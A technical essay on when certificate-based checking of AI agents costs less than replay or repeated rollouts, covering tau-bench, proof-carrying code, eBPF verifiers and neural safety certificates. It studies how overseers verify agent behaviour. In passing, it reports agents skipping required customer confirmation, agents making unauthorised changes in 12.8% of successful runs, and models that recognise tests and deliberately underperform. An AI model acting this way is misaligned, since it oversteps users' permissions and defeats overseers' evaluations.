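# When certificate-based checking of agent behavior costs less than replaying it

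## Checking an agent by certificate or by running it again

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as calling software tools, editing files, sending messages or moving a robot arm. Whoever oversees the agent needs to find out whether it behaved as required. One way is to run it again, many times if necessary, and watch. Another is to ask for a certificate, an object that comes with a program, an answer or an action and lets a small trusted program, the checker, confirm a stated property without redoing the work behind it. The party that produces the certificate, called the prover, may be the agent itself or its maker, and the overseer does not need to trust the prover.

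Computer scientists worked on certificates long before language-model agents existed. In 1991, László Babai and three co-authors imagined a single reliable PC monitoring many supercomputers that ran unreliable software. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, a 2015 survey by Walfish and Blumberg, opens with that passage. This line of work grew out of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a much stronger prover. Proof-carrying code, introduced in 1996, ships a program together with a proof that it is safe to run. More recently, control engineers have trained neural certificates, which are networks whose outputs can establish that a controller is safe or stable. In all of these approaches, someone has to do the work of producing the certificate, and any savings come later, for whoever checks it.

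### One task, four checks

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for an imaginary shop. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she wants whichever saves her the most money. The right outcome is to return the bottle for $54.04. A second language model plays Davis. The agent can read and change orders only through software tools, and the shop's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return. The agent's trajectory is the sequence of states, observations and actions in one such conversation.

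Replay means repeating a recorded run to see whether it gives the same result. This is difficult with a language model because the same prompt can produce a different reply the second time. Nakajima (2026), in *The Log is the Agent*, avoids this problem by storing every model reply and tool response in a log, indexed by a fingerprint of the request that produced it. On replay, the surrounding program runs again but receives the stored reply wherever it would call the model. A strict mode compares the new events with the recorded ones in order and stops at the first difference. In Nakajima's demonstration, an investment-research run with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls replays in under thirty seconds using only recorded responses.

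Replaying the water-bottle conversation tests whether the stored replies, fed through the program, lead to the reported return. It does not test whether the model gave those replies, since someone could have altered them beforehand. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) therefore signs and timestamps the record in *NovaFabric*, arguing that a log anyone can edit is not evidence. Calling a hosted model again cannot establish what it originally replied, because providers change their models without notice, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili counts such a call as a new experiment.

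A rollout is a fresh run of the agent, usually in a simulator, which the overseer uses to estimate how often the agent fails. Yao and colleagues ran their tasks repeatedly for this reason. An agent built on GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding in all of eight attempts, averaged over the tasks, was only about 25%. The results and the model both date from 2024, but the gap is still a good reason not to read much into one successful conversation.

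A privileged-state check uses the environment's true internal state, which the agent may not see, to determine whether a particular run ended well. In the water bottle example, the evaluator compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the single correct outcome, and checks whether the agent's messages contain the required sums of money. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) describes the general arrangement, in which the agent receives the task and the starting environment while the evaluator withholds the target state, the scoring rubric and the comparison program.

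A run can reach the right final state and still break the rules. Yao and colleagues point out that their agent might issue the return without asking Davis to confirm, which violates the policy but leaves the database the same. Checks that look only for the requested change also miss unauthorised changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with an explicit list of permitted changes. Among the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% also made a change nobody had authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. Comparing the whole database, as in τ-bench, would catch the unauthorised comment but not the missing confirmation, because that depends on the order of events.

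For a certificate, somebody must first write a specification, the precise statement of the property to prove. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe the usual language for rules about sequences of events, linear temporal logic. It adds operators such as U ("until") and □ ("always") to ordinary logic. Let R stand for "the agent issues a return" and C for "the customer has confirmed". The shop's rule becomes

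(¬R U C) ∨ □¬R

which means that either no return happens until a confirmation has come, or no return ever happens.

Suppose the agent's maker puts a thin layer of ordinary code between the language model and the return tool that blocks every return until Davis has pressed a confirm button. The maker can supply a proof that the layer obeys the formula whatever the model writes, and the checker goes through the proof step by step. An overseer who accepts the proof knows that the rule holds on every run the specification covers, including conversations that nobody has simulated. The proof doesn't show whether the agent returned the right item. Some certificates are much narrower, such as one attached to a single action, which covers only that action.

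### What an accepted certificate is worth

A certificate scheme is sound if the verifier never accepts a false claim, or does so only with a small stated probability. It is complete if the verifier accepts every true claim from an honest prover. In *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017), Wahby, Ji and colleagues stated both properties for a protocol in which one chip proves to another that it has computed correctly. An honest prover convinces the verifier with probability 1. The designers can make the probability of accepting a false output tiny, and this bound holds however the prover tries to cheat, because it depends only on the verifier's random choices.

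An overseer who fears disaster will usually give up completeness before soundness, and many practical methods are sound but incomplete. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe tools that compute outer bounds on a neural network's possible outputs for a given region of inputs. If the bounds exclude all unsafe outputs, the network is safe in that region. If the bounds are too loose, the result is inconclusive, even when the network is safe. Splitting the region into smaller pieces tightens the bounds, but the amount of computation grows exponentially in the worst case. In the survey's timings for an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs, while a sampling method mapped 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

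Soundness in this sense covers only the claim as written. Whether the claim means what the overseer hopes depends on the trusted base, which consists of the checker, the specification, the model of the world and the hardware. All of these must be correct for an accepted certificate to mean what it says. In the water-bottle case, the proof is worthless if the agent can press the confirm button itself, or if a second tool also issues returns and the specification omits it. With learned controllers, the model of the world is often the weak spot. Most methods assume that the environment's dynamics are known or closely approximated, as Marzari and colleagues note, but real systems meet disturbances and change over time.

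Testing also has a trusted base, though people seldom list it. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 rollouts across nine benchmarks and found that data had leaked into one of the agents they used on τ-bench. They had to discard the results they had paid to get from that agent.

### Who pays, and when a certificate breaks even

Wahby and colleagues divide the work in a proof system into three parts: a set-up phase that the verifier or someone it trusts carries out once per computation, the verifier's work on each use, and the prover's work. They observe that earlier studies generally left out the prover's work when asking whether the system was worthwhile. Yet even in the best general-purpose protocols of the time, the prover typically did at least ten million times the work of running the computation.

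The overseer's cost covers set-up and checking, the prover's cost covers making certificates, and the total cost is their sum. A certificate can lower the overseer's cost while raising the total enormously. An overseer with little computing power may accept this if the developer bears the prover's cost. An AI company checking its own agents bears both costs, so it has to consider the total.

For the overseer alone the comparison is simple. Say the certificate costs F once and c on each use, while the rival method costs r on each use. After N uses the overseer has spent F + cN with certificates and rN without them. The two are equal at

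N = F/(r − c)

and this number is the break-even point. If c is at least r, there is none.

Walfish and Blumberg compared checking a proof with redoing the computation on one small job, multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices. Redoing it with exact, many-digit arithmetic took 103 milliseconds. A system called Ginger checked a proof of the answer in 14 milliseconds, after about a day of set-up. At 89 milliseconds saved per use, making up for that day takes roughly 970,000 uses, close to the 980,000 they report. TinyRAM, which can handle far more kinds of program, took about 10 milliseconds per check but needed some nine months of set-up, so its extrapolated break-even was 265 million uses. A protocol by Justin Thaler needed no set-up and took 12 milliseconds per check, so it saved time from the first use, but it works only for computations with a suitably regular structure.

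All of these savings disappear if ordinary floating-point arithmetic is good enough, because multiplying the matrices that way takes 3.5 milliseconds, less than any of the checks. Savings depend on the baseline, so it deserves scrutiny whenever someone reports one. For large enough matrices, though, checking is faster even than floating-point multiplication, because checking time grows with the square of the matrix's width and multiplication time with its cube. The break-even point can therefore be a task size as well as a number of uses.

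If each certificate also costs the prover q, the break-even on total cost becomes F/(r − c − q). With q at ten million times r, the denominator is negative, so certificates never break even unless the prover's computing is vastly cheaper than the verifier's. Wahby and colleagues found a setting where it is. In their system, Giraffe, a fast chip from an untrusted factory produces the proofs and a slow chip from a trusted factory checks them. Compared with running everything on the slow chip, Giraffe breaks even on running costs, with all three parts included, at about 30 parallel copies of a computation.

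F also includes the labour of writing the specification, which people tend to forget because it isn't recorded as computer use. τ-bench used more than 40 trial runs for each of its 115 retail tasks, over 4,600 in total, to make sure that each customer's instructions allowed only one correct database. Each draft was tried with an agent and revised in light of what went wrong. This work was for a privileged-state check, so rival methods have an F too. The permission lists in *Task Success Is Not Enough* are also specifications, and the verdicts depend heavily on them. When a request is ambiguous, the benchmark treats any change before a clarifying question as unauthorised. Without those tasks, the share of successful runs with an unauthorised change drops from 12.8% to 4.1%.

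Finally, N counts only the uses before the work in F must be redone. A new version of the agent or a new company policy may require a new proof and perhaps a new specification. Overseers can sometimes increase N by making the reusable part more general. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) does this for audits of past runs. One model reads a long trajectory once and writes a ledger of what the agent did, and a second model checks each new policy using only the ledger. On 900 trajectories, a reader with 12 billion parameters did at least as well with narrative ledgers as with the full text. A ledger isn't a certificate, because no checker confirms that it is complete, but the same arithmetic applies, with F as the work of writing the ledger and N as the number of policies.

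### The price of a clean record

When the rival is a set of rollouts, r depends on how rare a failure the overseer wants to rule out. Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each run, independently. The chance that n runs show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An overseer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs this chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

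since ln 20 is 2.996 and −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p when p is small. The confidence here is a statement about the procedure: if the true rate were p or worse, a record this clean would turn up at most one time in twenty. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of language models. Lower confidence is cheaper. At 90% the numerator is 2.3, and *CORE-RL* (2026) accordingly asks for about 45 clean episodes to certify that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time.

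For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula gives 29,956 runs. For 1 in a million, it gives about 3 million. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 rollouts, or $1.84 each. At that average price, the two sets of runs would cost about $55,000 and $5.5 million. Ordinary evaluations are much smaller. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800, which would buy about 430 runs at the same price. Even if none of those runs failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.7%.

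Testing may also take more than 3/p runs, because even an agent that meets the target can fail during the test. An agent that fails once in 20,000 runs on average, half the target rate of 1 in 10,000, has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail less than once in about 285,000 runs. If it fails once, the overseer needs about 4.7/p runs in total instead of 3/p. In certificate terms, the zero-failure test has a stated soundness error of 5% and rather poor completeness.

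Everything so far depends on the runs being independent, but repeated runs of the same tasks are not independent evidence about customers in general. If every τ-bench task had the same 61% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row would be 0.61⁸, about 2%. The measured figure was about 25%, so the agent must succeed at some tasks almost every time and at others hardly ever. Suppose an overseer collects 30,000 runs by repeating the 115 retail tasks about 260 times each. If failure depends entirely on the task, there are only 115 independent observations, and a record with no failures supports a bound of about 2.6% on the failure rate, some 260 times weaker than the bound from 30,000 independent runs.

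The other assumption is that test conditions represent the conditions of use, which no number of runs can establish. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test's conclusion can depend on a detail of deployment. It considers tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous task with several milestones, in which the evaluator starts the agent at each milestone in turn. If the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones, the evaluator can claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, provided that every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports the same claim for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that the agent is no more capable in deployment than it was in the prepared test states, which the audit does not test. Kaur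 adds that a model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform in it.

The 3/p figure assumes passive sampling, and a tester who actively searches for failures can need fewer tests. Kaur considers a hypothetical attack procedure that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack of this kind is as informative as roughly 4,400 harmless answers on an ordinary benchmark that has to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000. However, the tester must know both percentages, and hardly anyone knows them for rare and serious failures.

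Every new version of the shop's customer-service agent needs a fresh set of runs, so r in the break-even formula is about $55,000 per version at the 1-in-10,000 level. Suppose, with invented figures, that the specification and first proof cost $200,000 and that adapting the proof to each version costs $5,000. The certificate then breaks even at the fourth version, or at the first if the level is 1 in a million. But the proof covers only the confirmation rule, while 30,000 graded conversations would also reveal wrong refunds and wrongly quoted savings. An overseer who cares about those errors still has to pay for runs to find them, and should count in r only the cost of the testing that the certificate makes unnecessary.

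## Safety proofs shipped with kernel programs

The figures for the shop's confirmation proof were invented, but operating-system researchers have measured real ones for a similar kind of certificate. The kernel is the central program of an operating system and can access all of the machine's memory. Users sometimes want to run small programs inside it, for example to sort network packets as they arrive. One stray write by such a program could corrupt the whole system, and the program's author may not be trustworthy.

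Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed proof-carrying code for programs loaded into a kernel. The kernel's designers publish a safety policy as the specification, and a program's producer attaches a proof that the program obeys it. The kernel computes a logical formula from the code and checks that the attached proof proves it. If it does, the program cannot break the policy on any input, and the kernel runs it at full speed with no further checks.

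The kernel computes the formula from the code it received, so a proof about a different program is no use to a cheat. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program is also safe. Necula and Lee expected a digital signature to be quicker to make and check, but a signature shows only where a program came from, not whether it is safe.

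### From machine code to a formula

In Necula and Lee's main example, the kernel keeps a table with one entry for each user's process. Each entry has two 8-byte words, a tag followed by a data word. A process may install code that reads its own entry, and the code may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. When the kernel calls this code, it puts the address of the tag in r0, one of the processor's registers (slots that hold one number each).

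The policy includes a precondition, which states what the kernel guarantees at the moment of the call:

r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0 ∧ rd(r0) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r0) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8))

Here rd(a) means that address a is safe to read, wr(a) means that it is safe to write, and sel(rm, a) is the contents of memory at a. ⊕ and ⊖ are 64-bit addition and subtraction, which wrap around on overflow. In words, r0 holds a valid 64-bit number, the code may read both the tag and the data word, and it may write the data word if the tag is not zero.

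The sample program adds one to the data word when the tag permits it:

```
1   ADDQ r0, 8, r1     r1 = address of the data word
2   LDQ  r0, 8(r0)     r0 = the data word
3   LDQ  r2, -8(r1)    r2 = the tag
4   ADDQ r0, 1, r0     add one to r0
5   BEQ  r2, L1        if the tag is zero, go to L1
6   STQ  r0, 0(r1)     store r0 as the new data word
L1  RET                return
```

To get the formula, the kernel works backwards from the end. Returning is always safe, so it begins with "true". Instruction 6 writes to the address in r1, which adds the requirement wr(r1). Instruction 5 skips the write when r2 is zero, so the requirement weakens to r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1). Instruction 3 reads the address r1 ⊖ 8 and puts what it finds there into r2. The kernel therefore adds rd(r1 ⊖ 8) and writes sel(rm, r1 ⊖ 8) in place of r2. Once it has dealt with instructions 2 and 1 in the same way, the formula refers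 only to memory and the starting value of r0:

rd(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ rd(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(rm, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 ⊕ 8))

Computer scientists call this kind of formula a verification condition. The producer has to prove that it follows from the precondition. The only step that needs any reasoning is showing that r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 equals r0, which holds because r0 is a valid 64-bit number. After that, every part of the formula appears in the precondition. If the programmer left out instruction 5, the formula would require wr(r0 ⊕ 8) unconditionally, which does not follow from the precondition, so no valid proof would exist.

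Necula and Lee's checker validated this proof in 1.4 milliseconds. The checker is about five pages of C code, short enough that a user who distrusts it could write their own. The trusted base is somewhat larger because it also includes the program that computes the formula, the permitted rules of inference, the precondition, and the assumption that the real processor behaves like the simplified model in the policy.

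### Four packet filters

For their main experiment, Necula and Lee used packet filters, small routines that select which incoming network packets to deliver to an application. The policy lets a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. All jumps must go forward, which guarantees that the filter finishes. They wrote four filters by hand in the machine language of the DEC Alpha, a fast processor of the time, and measured the overhead each proof added to the kernel.

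| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Size of whole file | Time to validate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| 4 | TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

Each file holds the code, the proof and a table of symbols that the checker needs. The proof is about three times as large as the code and makes up roughly half of the file.

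The three alternatives to certificates in this experiment check the filter every time it runs, and none uses replay. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF) interprets filters written in a restricted language and checks each memory access as it happens. Software fault isolation inserts checking instructions into ordinary machine code. Modula-3 is a programming language whose compiler adds checks wherever it cannot rule out an access beyond the end of an array. All three methods add a little work to every packet, whereas the kernel checks a certificate only once, when it loads the filter.

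Necula and Lee ran all the versions on a trace of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The certified filters were about 10 times faster than the BPF filters and about 25% faster than those with fault isolation. For Filter 4, the time saved by running faster made up for the time spent validating the proof after 1,200 packets against BPF, 10,500 against Modula-3 and 28,000 against fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets per second, so these counts correspond to 1.2, 10.5 and 28 seconds of traffic.

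These break-even points come early mainly because the proof takes little time to check. Dividing 1.71 milliseconds by each break-even packet count gives a saving of about 1.4 microseconds per packet against BPF, 0.16 against Modula-3 and 0.06 against fault isolation. At 1,000 packets per second, the certificate therefore saved at most 1.4 milliseconds of processor time per second, and it would save more on a busier network.

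The fault-isolation figure is the best estimate of how much run-time checks slow a filter, because those filters were the same hand-written code with checks inserted. BPF is slow largely because it interprets the filter, and a compiler could remove much of that overhead. The Modula-3 compiler kept unnecessary checks because the language gave the programmer no way to specify that every packet was at least 64 bytes long. In proof-carrying code, that minimum length is part of the precondition. The comparison with fault isolation is also imperfect, because Necula and Lee let those filters read anywhere in a 2,048-byte block around the packet. Enforcing the packet's true length would presumably have required more checks.

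The break-even points also exclude proving time, which was 5 to 10 seconds per filter when the prover needed no human help. To recover that time too, a single machine would need to filter roughly 3.5 to 7 million packets when compared with BPF (one to two hours of this traffic), or 80 to 160 million when compared with fault isolation (one to two days). But a producer has to prove a filter only once, and every machine that installs it can check the same proof, so proving time hardly matters for a widely used filter.

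Like the shop's confirmation proof, these proofs do not show that a program does its job, and a filter that rejected every packet would satisfy the policy. Run-time checks would miss that mistake too, but an ordinary test on recorded packets would probably catch it. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former doctoral student of Necula's, calls policies like this one isolation specifications, because they keep a program from interfering with its surroundings without requiring it to do its job. The essay proposes that AI agents that do not trust one another could exchange code with proofs about it. Some recent schemes apply the same design to an agent's individual actions.

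### The trouble with producing proofs

Kernels did not adopt the method soon after 1996, even though checking a proof took little computation. Necula and Lee themselves saw that the main obstacle was finding the proofs. They admitted that their own theorem prover was a toy. When it got stuck, the programmer had to supply a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than zero is also at least zero. The prover stored these facts and soon handled most practical packet filters without help, but no algorithm can find a proof for every safe program.

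Loops are much harder to handle than the straight-line code in the example, because the kernel computes the formula by working back from the end of the program, and a loop repeats the same instructions. The usual solution is a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the start of the loop. The invariant lets the producer split the program into loop-free pieces and prove each piece separately. Finding an invariant often takes insight into why the program works.

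Necula and Lee tried this with a routine of 39 instructions that computes the checksum of a packet header. It ran twice as fast as the version in the operating system, and the kernel could validate its proof in 3.6 milliseconds. But their prover could not discover invariants, so Necula and Lee wrote those by hand. They also warned that proofs can grow exponentially with the length of a program, especially one with long sequences of conditional branches, although none of their examples had this problem.

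The producer could make proving easier by inserting a few run-time checks at awkward places for the proof to rely on, though they slowed the program somewhat. Alternatively, a compiler could write the proof. When a programming language already guarantees memory safety, the compiler can carry the reasons why each access in the source program is safe into a proof about the machine code. Necula and Lee had a toy compiler that did this and planned to extend it. According to *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, most of the original work on proof-carrying code concentrated on memory safety and was tied to memory-safe languages such as Java. This made proofs practical to produce but limited them to a property that such languages could largely enforce anyway.

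### What a certificate could save in Linux

Linux instead checks kernel programs without a certificate. Users can load programs written in eBPF, an extended form of the BPF language, into the kernel for networking, tracing and security. Before accepting a program, the kernel analyses it with a large component called the eBPF verifier. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes the kernel as both finding and checking the proofs. The advantage is that the kernel need not trust the compiler or any other outside program.

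The eBPF verifier follows the paths a program might take and records, for each register, a range of possible values and the bits that may be set. Because these records are approximate and the verifier rejects a program whenever it cannot rule out an unsafe access, it is incomplete in the same way as tools that compute loose bounds on a neural network's outputs. It is not always sound either. Sun and Su note in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* that the whole verifier belongs to the trusted base, and that its complexity and frequent updates keep introducing bugs that undermine its guarantees.

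This analysis also happens only once, when the program loads, so a certificate no longer saves anything on each packet, and the packet-filter break-even points do not carry over. A certificate might instead save programmers the work of rewriting safe code until the verifier accepts it, or save the work of maintaining so much intricate code in the kernel.

Sun and Su's *eBPF Certificate Framework* (2025), known as BCF, addresses the first of these costs. It keeps the eBPF verifier and asks for a proof only where the verifier would otherwise reject the program. Sun first presented the idea to kernel developers at a conference in Vienna, in *Lazy Abstraction Refinement with Proof for an Enhanced Verifier* (2024), and proposed it for Linux in November 2025 with a set of 17 patches. According to the cover letter, Sun's *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (2025), when the verifier cannot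 continue its analysis, it goes back along the current path and works out exactly how each instruction computed the values in question. From this it derives a condition that would allow it to continue. A solver outside the kernel looks for a proof of the condition, and a checker inside the kernel examines whatever the solver returns.

One of Sun's examples contains a branch that the program can never reach. In simplified notation it runs as follows, with the values that w1 can really take on the right:

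```
w1 = a random 32-bit number
w1 = w1 shifted right 31 places, copying the sign    0 or -1
w1 = w1 AND -134                                     0 or -134
if w1 > -1, jump ahead                               -134 continues
if w1 is not -136, jump ahead                        nothing continues
copy r2, a register with no value yet
```

The last line would be an error, but execution can never reach it, because only −134 can pass the first test and only −136 could pass the second. After the AND, however, the verifier records only which bits of w1 may be set, not that they must be either all set or all clear. In binary, −136 is −134 with one bit cleared, so it fits the record, and the verifier follows the impossible path and rejects the program.

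With BCF, the verifier instead keeps the exact expression. Let s be the random number and t the result of shifting and masking it. The path is possible only if some s gives both t ≤ −1 and t = −136. The solver, cvc5, finds that no such s exists and returns a proof of 715 steps and 17,244 bytes. The checker goes through the steps and accepts the proof, so the verifier can drop the path and finish its analysis.

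An eBPF instruction normally takes eight bytes, so this proof is about 240 times as large as the nine-instruction program it concerns. Necula and Lee's proofs were about three times as large as their code. The difference comes partly from the solver, which breaks an argument that a person could give in two sentences into hundreds of small steps, each following one of 50 fixed rules. One rule allows the step from "A and B" to "A". The checker confirms that every step applies its rule correctly and that the last one reaches the requested conclusion.

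This uniformity keeps the checker simple. Sun puts the checker at about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for the kind of solver whose work it checks. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and developers can add a rule without reconsidering the others. In Sun's tests, proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took about three seconds to check. That is much longer than the few milliseconds of 1996, but the kernel would check a proof only when loading a program, and only the very largest proofs would take that long.

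### How much the 403 programs show

Sun reported that BCF allowed the kernel to accept 403 (79%) of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer, asked on the kernel mailing list why the evaluation used 512 programs when the public repository held about 1,500 program files. He called his message a small question and not yet a review. Many of the failures looked alike to him, and the accompanying paper gave only three examples of what the verifier got wrong, so he also asked what other gaps there were.

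Sun answered that the collection had 1,588 files before duplicates were removed. Many came from the same source code, compiled with different settings. Two files counted as different if the verifier examined a different number of instructions or states in each. In a second reply, Sun gave further examples, several of which arose because the verifier does not track how one register relates to another. In one, a program checks that a number is at most 499 before using it as a position in a 501-byte table. However, the program checks a copy of the number, and the verifier does not apply the result to the original. The verifier therefore allows for a position as high as 511 and rejects the program.

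Sun believed that small improvements to the verifier would not easily fix such cases, but agreed that many of the failures had similar causes and said that categorizing them all had proved difficult. The 79% success rate therefore applies to this collection, in which one troublesome pattern may appear many times under different compiler settings. It is good evidence that proofs can settle real cases that the verifier cannot, but much weaker evidence of how much rewriting BCF would spare the average eBPF programmer.

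BCF also does not shrink the trusted base. The safety of an accepted program still depends on the whole eBPF verifier, and now also on the proof checker and the code that derives the conditions. If the verifier wrongly considers an access safe, that access needs no proof. Sun argues that making the verifier itself more precise would add code that is harder to understand and maintain than a list of independent rules. That seems plausible, but maintainers would still have to take on thousands of lines of new code to accept more programs.

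### Shipping the loop invariants

Other projects would have the kernel rely on a checker instead of a full analysis. Exoverifier, as Fink describes it, separated finding proofs from checking them and expressed its proofs using a model of eBPF written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. In *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), programmers annotate their C code with the facts that a proof needs. One tool verifies the annotated code, a special compiler carries the annotations into eBPF, and a small checker examines the result. Hamza and Zavalia (2025), in *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, try to avoid most of the annotation work by inferring the certificates automatically outside the kernel.

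Fink and three colleagues at the Technical University of Munich focus on the loop invariants that Necula and Lee had to write by hand. In their design, a tool outside the kernel finds the invariants and sends them with the program. For example, if a loop reads a packet one byte at a time and p is the address of the next byte, a suitable invariant is that p never lies before the start of the packet or beyond its end. The checker confirms that this is true when the loop begins and that each pass keeps it true. It also confirms that the invariant, together with the loop's own test that p has not yet reached the end, makes every read safe. It needs to check the loop body only once, however long the packet is.

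The current verifier may have to analyze the loop again for every byte. Zingerman (2026) explains in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* that it explores loops one iteration at a time, and that nested loops can exhaust its limit of one million instructions even when each loop is fairly short. An invariant therefore saves more work as the number of iterations grows. Fink's preliminary results fit this pattern, with certificate checking doing particularly well on larger programs that otherwise require a lot of repeated analysis. The prototype handles only a subset of eBPF.

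A reader's comment on *Bounded loops in BPF for the 5.3 kernel* (2019), an article on the Linux news site LWN, had already suggested that users supply invariants for the kernel to check in this way, though the commenter had not tried it. Sun's 2025 message also mentions this as a possible later use of the BCF checker.

Linux has not merged BCF or any of these other checkers. Sun's 17 patches were a request for comments and included only a skeleton of the proof checker, with three more sets of patches to follow. In Fink's 2026 description, the kernel still finds and checks every proof itself. Meanwhile, kernel developers are improving the existing analysis. Zingerman's project would extend the eBPF verifier to infer how variables change from one iteration to the next, so that it could handle ordinary loops without exploring every iteration or receiving an invariant from outside.

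Run-time checks have also returned. The eBPF Foundation describes a project, ePass, that repairs some rejected programs by inserting checks where the verifier cannot establish safety in advance. This is close to what software fault isolation did in 1996 and has the same trade-off, since each inserted check takes time whenever it runs. After enough packets, a proof that made the check unnecessary would again save more time than it took to validate.

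Speed might also revive the original case for certificates. In *Safely Optimizing eBPF for Hardware and Workloads*, Zheng and Sun (2026) found that eBPF code ran 1.7 to 2.1 times slower than the same code compiled directly for the processor. They attribute most of the slowdown to the compiler that turns eBPF into machine code, which kernel developers keep simple because they have to trust it. They propose, among other changes, that the kernel accept machine code directly, as Necula and Lee's did, and use the eBPF verifier to check an eBPF simulation of that code. Applications ran up to 1.83 times faster this way. Zheng and Sun were still asking kernel developers whether the idea was worth pursuing.

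A kernel that relied on certificates alone would also need a much longer safety policy than the one for packet filters, which fits in a few lines. Fink calls the policy a central design problem. It has to cover every instruction, every kernel function that an eBPF program may call and every resource it may hold, and it has to change along with the kernel. Each new function would need rules for its safe use, which both the proof generator and the checker would have to follow.

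## Neural certificates for learned controllers

A neural network trained to fly a drone is called a learned controller. At each moment it receives the state of the system, meaning quantities such as position, speed and angle, and sets the motors accordingly. A proof about a packet filter can go through its few dozen instructions one at a time, but the network is a formula with hundreds or thousands of trained numbers and has no such steps. Its safety also depends on how the drone moves in response. To show that the drone never hits the ground, an overseer would apparently have to consider every trajectory it could follow.

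In control theory, an engineer can show that a system is safe by finding a function that assigns a number to each state and satisfies certain inequalities. If the inequalities hold at every state in a region, every trajectory that starts in the right place is safe. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that this replaces a condition on whole trajectories with a condition on individual states, which is easier to verify. A neural certificate is such a function computed by a neural network.

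The kernel's checker accepted a packet filter's proof in a few milliseconds, but with a neural certificate, checking is often the slowest step. Testing the inequalities at one state only requires evaluating the network there. Confirming them at all of the infinitely many states in a region can take hours. Wang and colleagues warn in a footnote that their use of "certificate" does not imply efficient verification. Most of the overseer's computation therefore happens up front, once for each controller.

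### Three kinds of certificate function

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles down at a target state x\*, as a pendulum with friction comes to rest. For a system that moves in discrete steps, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give conditions that amount to these:

V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1

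With κ = 0.1, V loses at least a tenth of its value at each step, so less than 1% remains after 44 steps. Since V is zero only at the target, the system must be approaching it. The engineer has to prove both that the conditions hold throughout a region and that the system cannot leave that region.

A barrier function proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, use this version:

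B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state

B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state

Ḃ(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0

Here Ḃ is the rate at which B changes as the system moves, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The third inequality limits how fast B can fall, and this limit shrinks to zero as B approaches zero. A system that starts with B ≥ 0 therefore never reaches the states where B is negative.

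A car is moving at speed v towards a wall at distance s, and its brakes can slow it at a rate a. It needs v²/2a to stop, so B = s − v²/2a is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Under full braking B stays constant, which satisfies the third inequality. While the car coasts, B falls at rate v. If α(B) = kB, the controller may coast as long as v is at most kB, and otherwise it must brake fully. Finding the barrier function for this car takes one line of algebra, but when the dynamics are too complicated to do this by hand, engineers train a neural network to find one.

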